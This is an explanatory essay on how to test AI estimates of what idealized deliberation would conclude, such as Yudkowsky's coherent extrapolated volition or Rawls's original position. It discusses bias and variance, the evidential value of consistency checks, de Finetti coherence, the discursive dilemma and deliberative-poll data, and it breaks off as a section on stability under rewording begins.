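# Checking AI estimates of what idealized deliberation would conclude

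## What is estimated, and why the true result is unavailable

An idealized deliberation is informed, fair and unhurried reflection or discussion that theorists can define but nobody can run. Philosophers use such deliberations to explain what makes a principle just or a rule binding. Under some proposals, an AI should act on what people would conclude if they had full information, unlimited time and fair conditions. That conclusion is the target result. Because the deliberation never takes place, an AI can only estimate the target result. An estimator is an AI model together with the prompt or simulation that produces the estimate.

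Related projects already simulate citizens' deliberation at scale or offer AI agents as citizens' digital representatives. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a critique of language models in democratic debate, notes that these projects assume the agents reason roughly as citizens would. For an idealized deliberation, nobody has ground truth, an independently known correct answer, against which to test such an assumption. People can still use a few checks, meaning tests of an estimate that anyone can run without knowing the target result: internal consistency, stability under rewording, agreement between models, and comparison with real but limited deliberation. How much each check can show depends on what exactly the AI is estimating and how the estimate can go wrong.

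### Three idealized procedures

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, wherever those wishes agree. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The full procedure idealizes people's speed of thought, character and company as well as their knowledge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer statement, describes people who know everything the AI knows, weigh all the arguments and understand themselves perfectly. The true result is unavailable because no such people exist to ask and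 no instrument can read a volition from a brain.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls idealized fairness by removing information. In his original position, people choose the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know economics and psychology in general, but not their own class, talents or idea of a good life. Nobody can forget that much, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the parties as "artificial persons" in a thought experiment. Rawls says anyone may "simulate the deliberations" by reasoning under the same restrictions, but the result is only an estimate of what the parties would choose. He wanted everyone who tried this, at any time, to reach the same principles, but people have reached different ones. Rawls arrived at equal basic liberties plus an economy arranged to favour the worst off, the economist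 John Harsanyi at the principle of average utility, and the philosopher Lara Buchak at a rule that gives the worst off extra weight without maximizing their position.

Jürgen Habermas's ideal speech situation idealizes the discussion itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists four conditions: the discussion excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution, everyone has an equal voice, participants do not deceive others or themselves, and nothing in the procedure coerces them. Real discussions rarely meet these conditions, and nobody can ever certify that one has. Habermas later dropped the phrase "ideal speech situation" because it sounded too much like a state that a real debate might reach or approximate. He came to treat the four conditions as assumptions people must make whenever they take an argument seriously.

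Unlike the other two, Habermas holds that a moral judgment is fully reasonable only if it comes out of actual discussion with everyone affected. An estimate could therefore be perfectly accurate and still lack the authority he reserves for real agreement. *The Deliberative Deficit* makes a related objection that a simulated democracy differs in kind from a real one, because language models start without the variety of perspectives that makes deliberation worth having and do not develop it along the way. This seems right about the process, but an estimate could still be accurate, since an estimator might predict where a debate ends without re-enacting it. However, the paper also cites evidence that simulated participants drift towards the model's baseline views as they talk, and this drift would move the estimate too.

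### A verdict, a share or a probability

Suppose a city is considering a charge on cars entering its centre, and someone wants to know what idealized deliberation would conclude. They could ask an AI for a verdict (whether the deliberators would approve the charge), a share (what percentage of them would support it) or a probability (how likely it is that they would endorse it).

The share of support and the probability of majority approval are both percentages, so they are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. An estimator that is confident support is between 51 and 53 percent should give a share of about 52 percent and a probability of majority approval close to 100 percent. An answer of "70 percent" to a loosely worded question could mean either, and the two readings require different tests.

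The choice of what to estimate also has to fit the procedure. The parties behind Rawls's veil of ignorance have the same information and reason equally well, so the same arguments convince all of them. Rawls concludes that one can study their agreement through a single party picked at random. The share in favour of a principle is then either 0 or 100 percent, so an estimate of 70 percent makes sense only as the probability that they would all favour it. In Yudkowsky's scheme, a share is meaningful but does not determine the verdict. Yudkowsky writes that a weak and muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 percent. An AI that correctly estimated the 60 percent and then reported approval could therefore give the wrong verdict. Shares are most suitable where people still disagree after discussion, as in deliberative polls, which survey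 a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing and moderated discussion.

A probability has to be assigned to a definite event. *Legitimate Deliberation*, a forum post proposing a variant of Yudkowsky's target, defines endorsement in a way that can supply one. Alice endorses Bob's belief about a question if she expects that she would adopt it on learning it. With the deliberators in Alice's place, the event is that they would adopt the statement in question by the end of their deliberation.

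A probability can express two different things. The result may be settled but unknown to the estimator, or the result itself may be open, which Yudkowsky calls "spread". For example, a person might have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on variables that are random or impossible for anyone to compute. A commenter on *Legitimate Deliberation* argues that human values are like this on a large scale, because people's preferences only loosely determine where deliberation starts. From slightly different starting points, internal conflicts are resolved differently, and the conclusions can disagree. If the commenter is right, an estimate of 30 percent for what the deliberators would conclude might be exactly right, or it might only reflect the estimator's ignorance.

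How an AI should use an estimated probability depends on the action it is considering. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 percent chance that humanity's unrecognizably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. When spread and self-contradiction grow too large, he wants the AI to leave the question open and call a programmer rather than guess. An error of the same size can therefore be harmless in one use and serious in another, and an estimator that reports only a verdict omits the information a user needs to tell which.

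### How this differs from forecasting

Predictions of what people would conclude after idealized deliberation can't be checked the way ordinary forecasts can, because the true result is never observed. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 percent chance finds out the next day whether it rained. One day proves little, but after a few hundred forecasts anyone can count how often it rained when the forecaster said 70 percent. If it rained only half the time, the forecaster has been overestimating the chance of rain and can correct for it. An estimator of a target result has no outcomes to compare with its answers, so it builds up no track record even after ten thousand questions.

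*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem. In the study, 391 people in the United Kingdom gave their stances on three topics, read Reddit comments and then updated those stances. Six language models simulated each participant from a profile of demographic and personality traits. All six failed to reproduce the initial stances, and all six failed to simulate the updates faithfully when they started from stances they had generated themselves. The profiles did not consistently help. These findings are discouraging because the task was modest, involving only a single round of reading. The researchers could detect the failures because they could compare each simulated participant with a real one. If they had asked what the same 391 people would think after unlimited reading and discussion, the models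 could have produced numbers just as fluently, but there would have been no real answers to reveal the errors.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) makes the same distinction. It argues that an AI should first meet a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, partly because people can check accuracy and competence against external facts today, but cannot do so for the output of coherent extrapolated volition.

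Asking living people whether they accept the AI's answer is a workable check for small idealizations, but it becomes less informative the further the deliberation departs from present conditions. If Fred can look inside the boxes, he can confirm that he wanted box B. Yudkowsky calls this a short-distance extrapolation, meaning one that a person would readily agree with once it was explained. At medium distance, the person would need long education and argument first, and at long distance, they would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Yudkowsky gives the example of Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would have been horrified by the end of slavery, and most abolitionists by interracial marriage, but these reactions would have been a bad guide to what they would have thought after two centuries of argument.

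A trusted individual could not supply ground truth either. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the extrapolated outcome and either approve or reject it. The judge might stop a disaster, but would still be an unidealized person forming an opinion about the outcome, and may err. Yudkowsky says that if he wrote down ten dilemmas of the kind such a judge would face, he would not get all ten right.

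Arbital compares the proposal to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree that experiment should settle it. People who disagree about values could likewise agree to settle their dispute by extrapolation. This comparison explains the proposal's appeal. However, nobody can run the extrapolation and read the result, as physicists can with an experiment.

All of this assumes there is a fact about what the deliberators would conclude, whether or not anyone can learn it. Some philosophers deny this. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, for instance, objects that the parties in the original position might be unable to decide among several reasonable principles, which would leave their choice indeterminate.

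### Bias, noise and two imagined estimators

An estimator's error on a question consists of bias, which stays the same when the question is repeated or reworded, and noise, which varies.

The division is exact. Let t be the target result, X the answer to a wording drawn at random, and m the average answer over all the wordings. The error X − t equals (X − m) + (m − t). Squaring that sum gives the square of each bracket plus a cross term, 2(X − m)(m − t). Averaged over the wordings, the cross term vanishes, since deviations from a mean always sum to zero. What is left is the average of (X − m)², which is the variance of the answers and measures noise, and (m − t)², which is the square of the bias:

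mean squared error = bias squared + variance

Suppose that 45 percent of the deliberators would support the city's charge on cars after idealized deliberation. Nobody could know this in practice. Two estimators each answer five wordings of the question.

| Estimator | Answers (percent support) | Mean | Bias | Bias squared | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 25 | 625 | 0 | 625 |
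| B | 35, 40, 45, 50, 60 | 46 | 1 | 1 | 74 | 75 |

Estimator A gives the same answer under every wording, and that answer is 25 points too high. Estimator B's answers span 25 points, which makes it look uncertain, but they scatter around nearly the right value, and its mean squared error is less than an eighth of A's. If the city wanted a verdict by simple majority, A's answers would wrongly approve the charge under every wording. B's would reject it under three wordings, tie under one and approve it under one. B is also easy to improve by averaging its five answers, which gives 46, one point off, while the average of A's is still 70.

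Without the stipulated 45, an observer can still fill in the columns for the answers, the mean and the variance, but not those for bias and total error. The only remaining difference in quality between the two estimators favours A. On these answers, A has the smaller error if true support is above about 56.5 percent, and B does if it is below. The answers are the same in both cases and true support cannot be observed, so the observer needs some opinion about the target result even to judge which estimator is more likely to be better.

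Survey researchers and psychologists have older terms for this problem, reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements give the same answer, and validity is how well a measurement captures what its users want to measure. A is perfectly reliable, but its answer to this question is far from the target.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the training of AI models, where paid annotators rate a model's answers. Asked how "helpful" an answer is, one annotator takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may give the same rating week after week, so their ratings are reliable, but they measure different things. According to the paper, checks for consistency alone cannot detect this mismatch.

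An estimator can go wrong in the same way by reporting a substitute for the target result, such as present opinion. If 70 percent of residents support the charge today, an AI that has absorbed a great deal of public comment may answer 70 no matter how the prompt describes the deliberation, which would produce a record like A's. Telling a model to imagine full information and unlimited time does not ensure that it does so. Yudkowsky made this point about his own proposal long before language models, observing that one could attach the label "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that models a potted plant in Fred's place and decodes the waving of its leaves.

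An estimator can have low validity without large bias, although the two often go together. Bias is a property of its answer to a particular question, while validity concerns what it tracks across questions. For example, an estimator that reports present opinion has no bias on questions where deliberation would leave opinion unchanged, but it will be wrong where deliberation would change opinion. Those are the cases where consulting idealized deliberation is useful, so a user who plans to rely on an AI for them needs validity.

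In survey research, answers that stay stable over time and across wordings are some evidence that a respondent has a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random replies, which suggests that they had no settled opinion to report. But survey researchers want to know the respondent's own opinion. A steady answer from an AI suggests that the AI has a settled answer, but it doesn't show whether that answer belongs to the imagined deliberators, the present public or the model itself.

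### What passing a check is worth

A check that does not use the target result can still provide evidence about accuracy. Passing counts in favour of an estimator only to the extent that accurate estimators pass more often than inaccurate ones. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 estimators are accurate, say within five points of the target result, so one picked at random has a 30 percent chance of being accurate. Suppose also that accurate estimators pass a check 95 percent of the time and inaccurate ones 70 percent of the time. Then 285 accurate estimators and 490 inaccurate ones pass, so 285 of the 775 that pass are accurate. A developer could truthfully announce that its estimator had passed a check that 95 percent of accurate estimators pass, but a careful listener's confidence that it is accurate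 would rise only from 30 percent to about 37 percent.

The 95 percent pass rate for accurate estimators means very little without the pass rate for inaccurate ones. If inaccurate estimators passed only 10 percent of the time, a pass would raise the probability that an estimator is accurate from 0.30 to about 0.80. If they also passed 95 percent of the time, the probability would stay at 0.30.

Failing the check is more informative than passing it in this example. Only 15 accurate estimators fail, against 210 inaccurate ones, so a failure cuts the probability that an estimator is accurate from 0.30 to about 0.07. A check can therefore give good reason to distrust an estimator that fails, even if passing gives little reason to trust it. Habermas's account of real discussion has a similar asymmetry. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, scrutiny can reveal an exclusion, a suppressed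 argument or manipulation, any of which counts against the outcome, but no amount of scrutiny can certify that the discussion was free of them.

Under the definition of a check, passing can even lower the probability that an estimator is accurate. If a developer tests for steadiness by failing any estimator whose answers spread over more than ten points, A passes and B fails. If that pattern were typical, and 60 percent of accurate estimators passed compared with 90 percent of inaccurate ones, passing would lower the probability of accuracy from 0.30 to about 0.22.

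The two pass rates can't be measured directly, because that would require sorting estimators into accurate and inaccurate ones, and nobody has the ground truth needed to do that. The rates can instead be inferred from an argument about what an accurate estimator could or could not do, or measured on questions whose answers people know, on the assumption that estimators behave similarly on questions whose answers people don't know. Either method can be sound, but it has to be defended separately for each check. A pass rate measured on questions about present opinion, for example, may be a poor guide to the rate on questions where deliberation would change people's minds.

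The pass rates also depend on how people use the check. Arbital warns against trying a dozen definitions of coherent extrapolated volition until one gives acceptable results. It suggests that the chosen definition would probably be "the first answer all of whose remaining flaws were hidden." The same problem arises when a developer adjusts a prompt until the answers stop contradicting one another or stop changing when the question is reworded. With enough attempts, almost any estimator passes, whether or not it is accurate. Both pass rates then approach 100 percent, and the probability that a passing estimator is accurate returns to 0.30, its value before the check.

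## What internal consistency can show

An AI's answers to related questions about the same deliberation can contradict one another. If the AI estimates that 70 percent of the deliberators would support the city's charge on cars and that 45 percent would oppose it, at least one of those figures is wrong. Some pass rates for consistency checks follow from proofs, and researchers have measured others on questions with known answers.

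### The general form of a consistency check

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives such tests a general form. A consistency check pairs a relation P between questions with a relation Q between answers, so that whenever P holds between the questions, Q must hold between the true answers. A tester picks questions related by P, collects the model's answers and looks for violations of Q. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. A team must survive the group stage to win (P), so the model must give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of surviving it (Q). If it gives 40 percent, at least one of the two answers is wrong, but the check does not reveal which.

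The definition requires true answers to exist and to satisfy Q, even if nobody knows them. That is a safe assumption about football, but less so about an idealized deliberation, whose conclusions might contradict one another.

Fluri and his colleagues tried the method in three areas where people struggle to judge single answers. In chess, they rotated and mirrored 200,000 positions in ways that could not affect who was winning, and had Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human, score each version from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its scores for equivalent positions differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. In forecasting, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two probabilities added up to less than 80 percent or more than 120 percent in 10.9 percent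 of pairs, compared with 52.6 percent for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. In law, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

The two language models are long out of date, but the chess engine Leela still shows that an estimator can give contradictory evaluations and be superhuman. A contradiction therefore proves that there is an error somewhere, but not that the estimator is poor overall. A low count of contradictions also depends partly on where the tester looks. In the chess experiments, an automated search for troublesome positions found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling did.

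### How well inconsistency has predicted error

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured the link between inconsistency and error directly. They asked eight language models to forecast events that had been decided since the models' training data ended. They scored accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). They then correlated the forecasters' scores with their inconsistency on ten checks. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency tracked error perfectly, and 0 that it did not track error at all.

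The correlations between inconsistency and error ranged from −0.36 to 0.92, depending on the check, the set of questions and the way of measuring inconsistency. The most informative check multiplied the probability of one event by the probability of a second event given the first, and compared the product with the stated probability of both. Its correlations were between 0.69 and 0.92. The simplest check, on an event and its negation, was much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 or more on questions from prediction markets but −0.36 and −0.13 on questions written from news articles. On the news questions, forecasters that contradicted themselves less were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

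Pooling all ten checks gave correlations between 0.49 and 0.85. Part of this correlation reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, the models' error rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam unrelated to forecasting, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.38 and 0.55. The researchers also acknowledge that their sample of forecasters was small.

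Making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate, even if consistency and accuracy are correlated across models. Paleka and colleagues tested this by building a forecaster that asks a model several related questions, finds a consistent set of probabilities close to its answers, and reports the adjusted figure. Its forecasts became more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. Some evidence suggests that training a model to be more accurate can make it more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its contradictions became less severe, although the training did not target them.

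The simplest checks may also be getting less useful for telling good forecasters from bad ones. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of AI forecasting, found that most of the models it tested already handled mutually exclusive and nested outcomes correctly. When most models pass a check, passing it is only weak evidence of accuracy.

Computer programs allow a more exact comparison, because a tester can run them and see whether they work. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had 16 language models write ten programs for each of 590 small programming tasks. They defined a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two of its programs give different outputs for the same randomly chosen input, and its error as the probability that one program's output is wrong. When two outputs differ, at least one is wrong.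 The probability of a difference therefore cannot exceed the probability that the first output is wrong plus the probability that the second is wrong:

incoherence ≤ 2 × error

A model with no error on a task must have no incoherence, so the check never raises a false alarm, but it does miss errors. Among tasks on which a model made mistakes, its programs disagreed in 69 percent of cases on one standard task set and 66 percent on another. Where the programs all agreed, the average error was 19 percent instead of 30 on the first set and 5 percent instead of 11 on the second. Across tasks, incoherence and error correlated at 0.56 on the first set and 0.69 on the second.

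These rates are good for a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. If accurate estimators of deliberation always passed a check and inaccurate ones passed 31 percent of the time, a pass would raise the probability that an estimator is accurate from 0.30 to about 0.58. But the programs' errors were unusually easy to detect because they often differed from one attempt to the next. When the researchers increased the randomness of GPT-4o's output, the detection rate on the first set of tasks rose from 54 to 81 percent. A model that makes the same mistake in every program has an incoherence of zero, however large its error. The check would therefore miss an estimator like A, which answers 70 percent every time when the target result is 45.

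### Checks that suit an estimate of deliberation

At least four consistency checks apply naturally to estimates of what deliberators would conclude.

Two statements form a complement pair if exactly one of them is true, such as "the city should introduce the charge" and "the city should not introduce the charge". If every deliberator accepts exactly one of the two, the shares must add up to 100 percent. The question therefore has to exclude undecided deliberators or specify how to count them. Otherwise, if 10 percent stay undecided, the right answers might be 50 and 40 percent, and an accurate estimator would appear inconsistent.

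A tester can also ask about two statements separately and then together. Let A be "the charge would cut traffic" and B "the charge would be fair to drivers on low incomes". If 80 percent of the deliberators accept A and 70 percent accept B, at most 70 percent can accept both. At least 50 percent must, because only 20 percent reject A and 30 percent reject B. Writing a, b and c for the shares that accept A, B and both:

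max(a + b − 1, 0) ≤ c ≤ min(a, b)

An AI's estimate for a whole group must equal the average of its estimates for the subgroups, weighted by their size. If 60 percent of the deliberators own cars, and the AI estimates support at 30 percent among owners and 70 percent among the others, its estimate of total support must be 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 46 percent.

The fourth check is whether the AI expects its own estimate to move in a predictable direction. Suppose an AI puts the chance of approval at 60 percent. It also says that the new arguments from another week of the deliberation are equally likely to favour the charge or count against it, and that after reading them its estimate would be 80 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second. Those estimates average 65 percent, so the AI already has reason to say 65 percent. Statisticians call a sequence of estimates with no predictable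 drift a martingale, and Andrews notes that Kim and colleagues (2026) found language models violating this requirement.

This check is particularly relevant to deliberation because opinion itself may drift predictably. If 70 percent of people support the charge today and the AI expects argument to reduce support to 45 percent, the decline is consistent, but the AI's estimate of the final share should be 45 percent from the beginning. The check can therefore expose an AI that reports present opinion even though it expects deliberation to change it, but not one that reports present opinion and expects no change.

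### What a failure proves

Take the answers of 0.70 for a statement X and 0.45 for not-X, and read them first as shares. Let s be the true share for X, so that the true share for not-X is 1 − s. The two errors are 0.70 − s and 0.45 − (1 − s). When they are added, s cancels and 0.15 is left. The sizes of two numbers, ignoring their signs, always add up to at least the size of their sum, so the errors total at least 0.15 and average at least 0.075. This holds for every possible value of s. In general, for answers p and q to a complement pair:

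average error ≥ |p + q − 1| / 2

The bound is only a minimum for the average error. The average error is exactly 0.075 if s is between 0.55 and 0.70, but if s is 0.20, the errors are 0.50 and 0.35, which average 0.425. The bound also applies to each model separately, so it still holds for the first model even if a second model gives the same contradictory pair.

A tester can use this result to set a pass mark that never fails an estimator that is accurate on both questions. If an answer counts as accurate when it is within five points of the target result, two accurate answers must add up to between 90 and 110 percent, so the tester can fail any estimator whose total falls outside that range. Answers of 70 and 45 percent add up to 115, so at least one of them is inaccurate.

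Now read the same numbers as probabilities. X is the event that the deliberators would approve the charge, and it is either true or false. Compare the AI's answers with a consistent pair made by taking 0.075 off each:

| Answers for X and not-X | Total squared error if X is true | Total squared error if X is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.45 | 0.293 | 0.793 |
| 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.781 |

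The consistent pair has the smaller error in both cases, so the AI could have done better without learning anything about the deliberators. If each pair of answers is plotted as a point on a plane, the consistent pairs form a straight line between the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it brings the answers closer to both possible truths. By Pythagoras' theorem, each squared distance falls by the square of the distance moved, which here is 0.075² + 0.075², or about 0.011.

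This is an instance of a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. Any set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability has a consistent alternative with a lower total squared error in every possible case, and no consistent set has such an alternative. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the same for every continuous scoring rule that rewards forecasters for stating their honest probabilities. De Finetti also defined consistency in terms of bets. For example, an AI that would pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if X is true, and 0.45 for a ticket worth 1 if X is false, would spend 1.15 on the two and always get back exactly 1. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) compares the two definitions.

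The proof is exact, but the improvement it guarantees is small. If X is false, removing the contradiction reduces the total squared error only from 0.793 to 0.781. The guarantee also applies to the total error of the two answers, not to each answer separately. If X is true, lowering the first answer from 0.70 to 0.625 makes it less accurate, and the total error falls only because the other answer improves more. A developer who repairs the contradiction and then keeps only the answer to the original question may therefore lose accuracy. The adjusted forecaster that Paleka and colleagues built reported only that answer, which may be part of the reason it was not reliably more accurate.

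### Why the opposite estimate also passes

Estimates can be consistent and completely wrong, because they stay consistent if each one is replaced with its complement. An AI that gives 70 percent for X and 30 percent for not-X passes the complement check, but it would also pass with 30 and 70. If car owners are 60 percent of the population, support of 30 percent among them and 70 percent among everyone else requires a total of 46 percent. If those levels of support are swapped, the required total is 54 percent. Similarly, an estimate of 65 percent that is the average of 80 and 50 becomes 35, the average of 20 and 50.

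With conjunctions, swapping each answer separately can break the rule. The table starts from a consistent estimate for A and B, two statements about the charge.

| Statement | Original estimate | Each answer swapped separately | A and B swapped, the rest recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the charge would cut traffic | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| B: it would be fair to drivers on low incomes | 70 | 30 | 30 |
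| Both A and B | 60 | 40 | 10 |

The third column is inconsistent, since 40 percent of deliberators cannot accept both statements if only 20 percent accept A. The last column comes from reversing every deliberator's opinion of A and of B and counting again. In the original estimate, 60 percent accept both statements, 20 percent only A, 10 percent only B and 10 percent neither. After the reversal, the 10 percent who accepted neither now accept both. Every deliberator still has consistent opinions, so the new shares satisfy all the constraints.

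The same construction works for any number of logically independent basic statements. For every consistent estimate, there is another consistent estimate that gives the opposite answer on each basic statement. A user who checks only for contradictions therefore can't tell which of the two is closer to the target result.

Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, found a similar symmetry when they tried to infer the accuracy of automatic classifiers without correct labels. Reversing every true answer and every error rate leaves the pattern of agreement between the classifiers unchanged. They found that logical constraints sometimes distinguish the two cases, because some constraints no longer hold when the answers are reversed. When the constraints were not enough, they assumed that most classifiers do better than chance. That assumption is reasonable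 for sorting phrases into cities and animals, but for predicting the conclusions of an idealized deliberation, it assumes much of what the check was supposed to establish.

Opposites are only one kind of consistent error. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster that answers 50 percent to everything passes the checks on negation, rewording and expected evidence. A more realistic worry is an estimator that reports present opinion. Predd and colleagues prove another of de Finetti's results, that a set of probabilities is consistent exactly when it is a weighted average of consistent yes-or-no patterns. The shares in a survey are averages of this kind, with one pattern for each respondent, so they satisfy the rules for complements, conjunctions and subgroups if the respondents don't contradict themselves. An AI that reproduces today's opinion accurately will therefore pass all three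 checks, whether or not deliberation would change people's minds. Training a model to pass the checks doesn't solve this problem, because reporting present opinion would satisfy the training.

Andrews favours using consistency to evaluate and train models, but he also concedes that although a model that satisfies every axiom of rational choice has well-defined beliefs and goals, these could be arbitrary.

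### When the target result contradicts itself

A contradiction proves an error only if the true answers are free of contradictions. For the conclusions of a group, this can fail even when every member is perfectly consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed the problem, known as the discursive dilemma, building on earlier work about panels of judges. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, illustrates it with three people, whose votes look like this when applied to the charge on cars:

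| | A: it would cut traffic | B: it would be fair | Both A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three accept that the charge would cut traffic, and two accept that it would be fair, but only one accepts both. If idealized deliberators split in the same proportions and the target result is the majority view, the correct answers are yes to each claim separately and no to the two together. An accurate estimator would then fail the conjunction check, while one that answered yes to all three questions would pass despite getting the last one wrong.

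The contradiction disappears if the AI estimates the share of people who accept each claim. The shares in the table are 67, 67 and 33 percent, and the rule for conjunctions allows anything from 33 to 67 percent for the last one. By de Finetti's result about averages, the shares of any group of consistent people will pass the consistency checks. Probabilities of majority approval can fail them, because a majority accepting "A and B" is a different event from a majority accepting A and a majority accepting B. An AI that was certain of the votes in the table would correctly give probabilities of 1, 1 and 0, but the rule requires the third to be 1 when the first two are.

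Before treating a violation as an error, a tester therefore needs to know what the AI is estimating. Assuming that individual deliberators are consistent and that everyone takes a side, these are the constraints that hold:

| Check | Shares | Probability of majority acceptance | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement pair | Add up to 100 percent | Add up to 100 percent, if ties are impossible | Exactly one accepted, if ties are impossible |
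| Conjunction | Upper and lower limits both hold | Only the upper limit holds | Accepted only if both parts are, but may be rejected even then |
| Subgroups | Weighted average equals the total | No averaging rule | Accepted overall if every subgroup accepts |
| Expected later estimate | Average equals today's estimate | Average equals today's estimate | No averaging rule |

Shares suit consistency checks best because all four checks apply to them in full. If a user needs a verdict, the AI can estimate the shares and the user can derive the verdict from them.

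Deriving a verdict still requires a rule, and List describes two that give opposite results for the votes in the table. Under a premise-based procedure, the group votes on A and on B and draws the logical conclusion, so it accepts both. Under a conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on the last column and rejects it. A proposal that refers to "what people would conclude" without choosing a rule does not define its target in such cases. Rawls's original position avoids this problem because its parties are unanimous, and a unanimous group is as consistent as each of its members.

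### Whether deliberation makes opinions more orderly

Real groups rarely become unanimous, but some political theorists argue that deliberation still makes majorities less likely to contradict themselves when ranking options. If a third of a group prefers x to y to z, another third y to z to x, and the rest z to x to y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, so no option wins. This can't happen if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged in one line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. For example, the options might be no charge, a low charge and a high charge. The favourite of the person in the middle then beats every alternative, so people need to agree only about how the options line up, not about which is best.

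*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether discussion has this effect, using nine deliberative polls covering thirteen issues. For each issue, the paper calculated the largest proportion of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. On average, this proportion rose from about 0.51 before deliberation to 0.61 afterwards. The largest increase, from 0.52 to 0.80, came in New Haven, Connecticut, on whether neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue. Among participants who ended the weekend better informed, the proportion rose by an average of 0.147, compared with 0.052 among the rest, which suggests that learning played a part. Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average.

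These results give some reason to expect that longer and better-informed deliberation would produce orderly majorities, but the extrapolation is uncertain. The proportion of people whose rankings fit on a single line did not increase on average for the three issues the public had already debated most: the British monarchy, an Australian republic and New Haven's airport. The researchers expected little change there because they thought earlier debate had already produced most of the effect. However, the average proportion on those issues was only about 0.75, and with three options and no ties it can never be lower than two-thirds, so years of public debate had apparently not brought opinion close to a single line. List also reports the objection that many issues do not fit on one line at all, although he notes that weaker kinds of order are enough to prevent cycles and that cycles seem to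 be rare in practice.

The data also don't bear on the discursive dilemma, because they concern rankings of policies, while the dilemma arises from yes-or-no judgments on logically connected statements. People who agree on how to line up the possible charges can still disagree about traffic and fairness in the way the three voters do.

In the same polls, each of the thirteen issues had an option that beat or tied with every other option in majority votes, both before and after deliberation. On eight of the issues, it was a different option afterwards. An AI that reported the earlier winner as the outcome of deliberation would have been wrong on those eight, and a check for majority cycles would not have caught the errors.

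## What stability under rewording can show

Consistency checks compare an AI's answers to different questions. A tester can also ask the AI the same question several times, in identical or different words, and see whether the answer changes. Whether a different answer counts against the AI depends on what the tester changed.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose the original prompt asks what share of a city's residents would support the charge on cars after unlimited discussion with full information.

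| Change | Example | Should the estimate stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same prompt in a new conversation | Yes |
| Rewording | "What percentage would back the charge?" | Yes |
| Format | Listing "oppose" before "support", or labelling the options A and B instead of 1 and 2 | Yes |
| Procedure | Residents deliberate without knowing whether they own a car | Not necessarily |

Changing the deliberation procedure changes which result the AI is estimating. People who don't know whether they own a car may reach a different conclusion from people who know, so an accurate estimator may have to give a different answer for each procedure.

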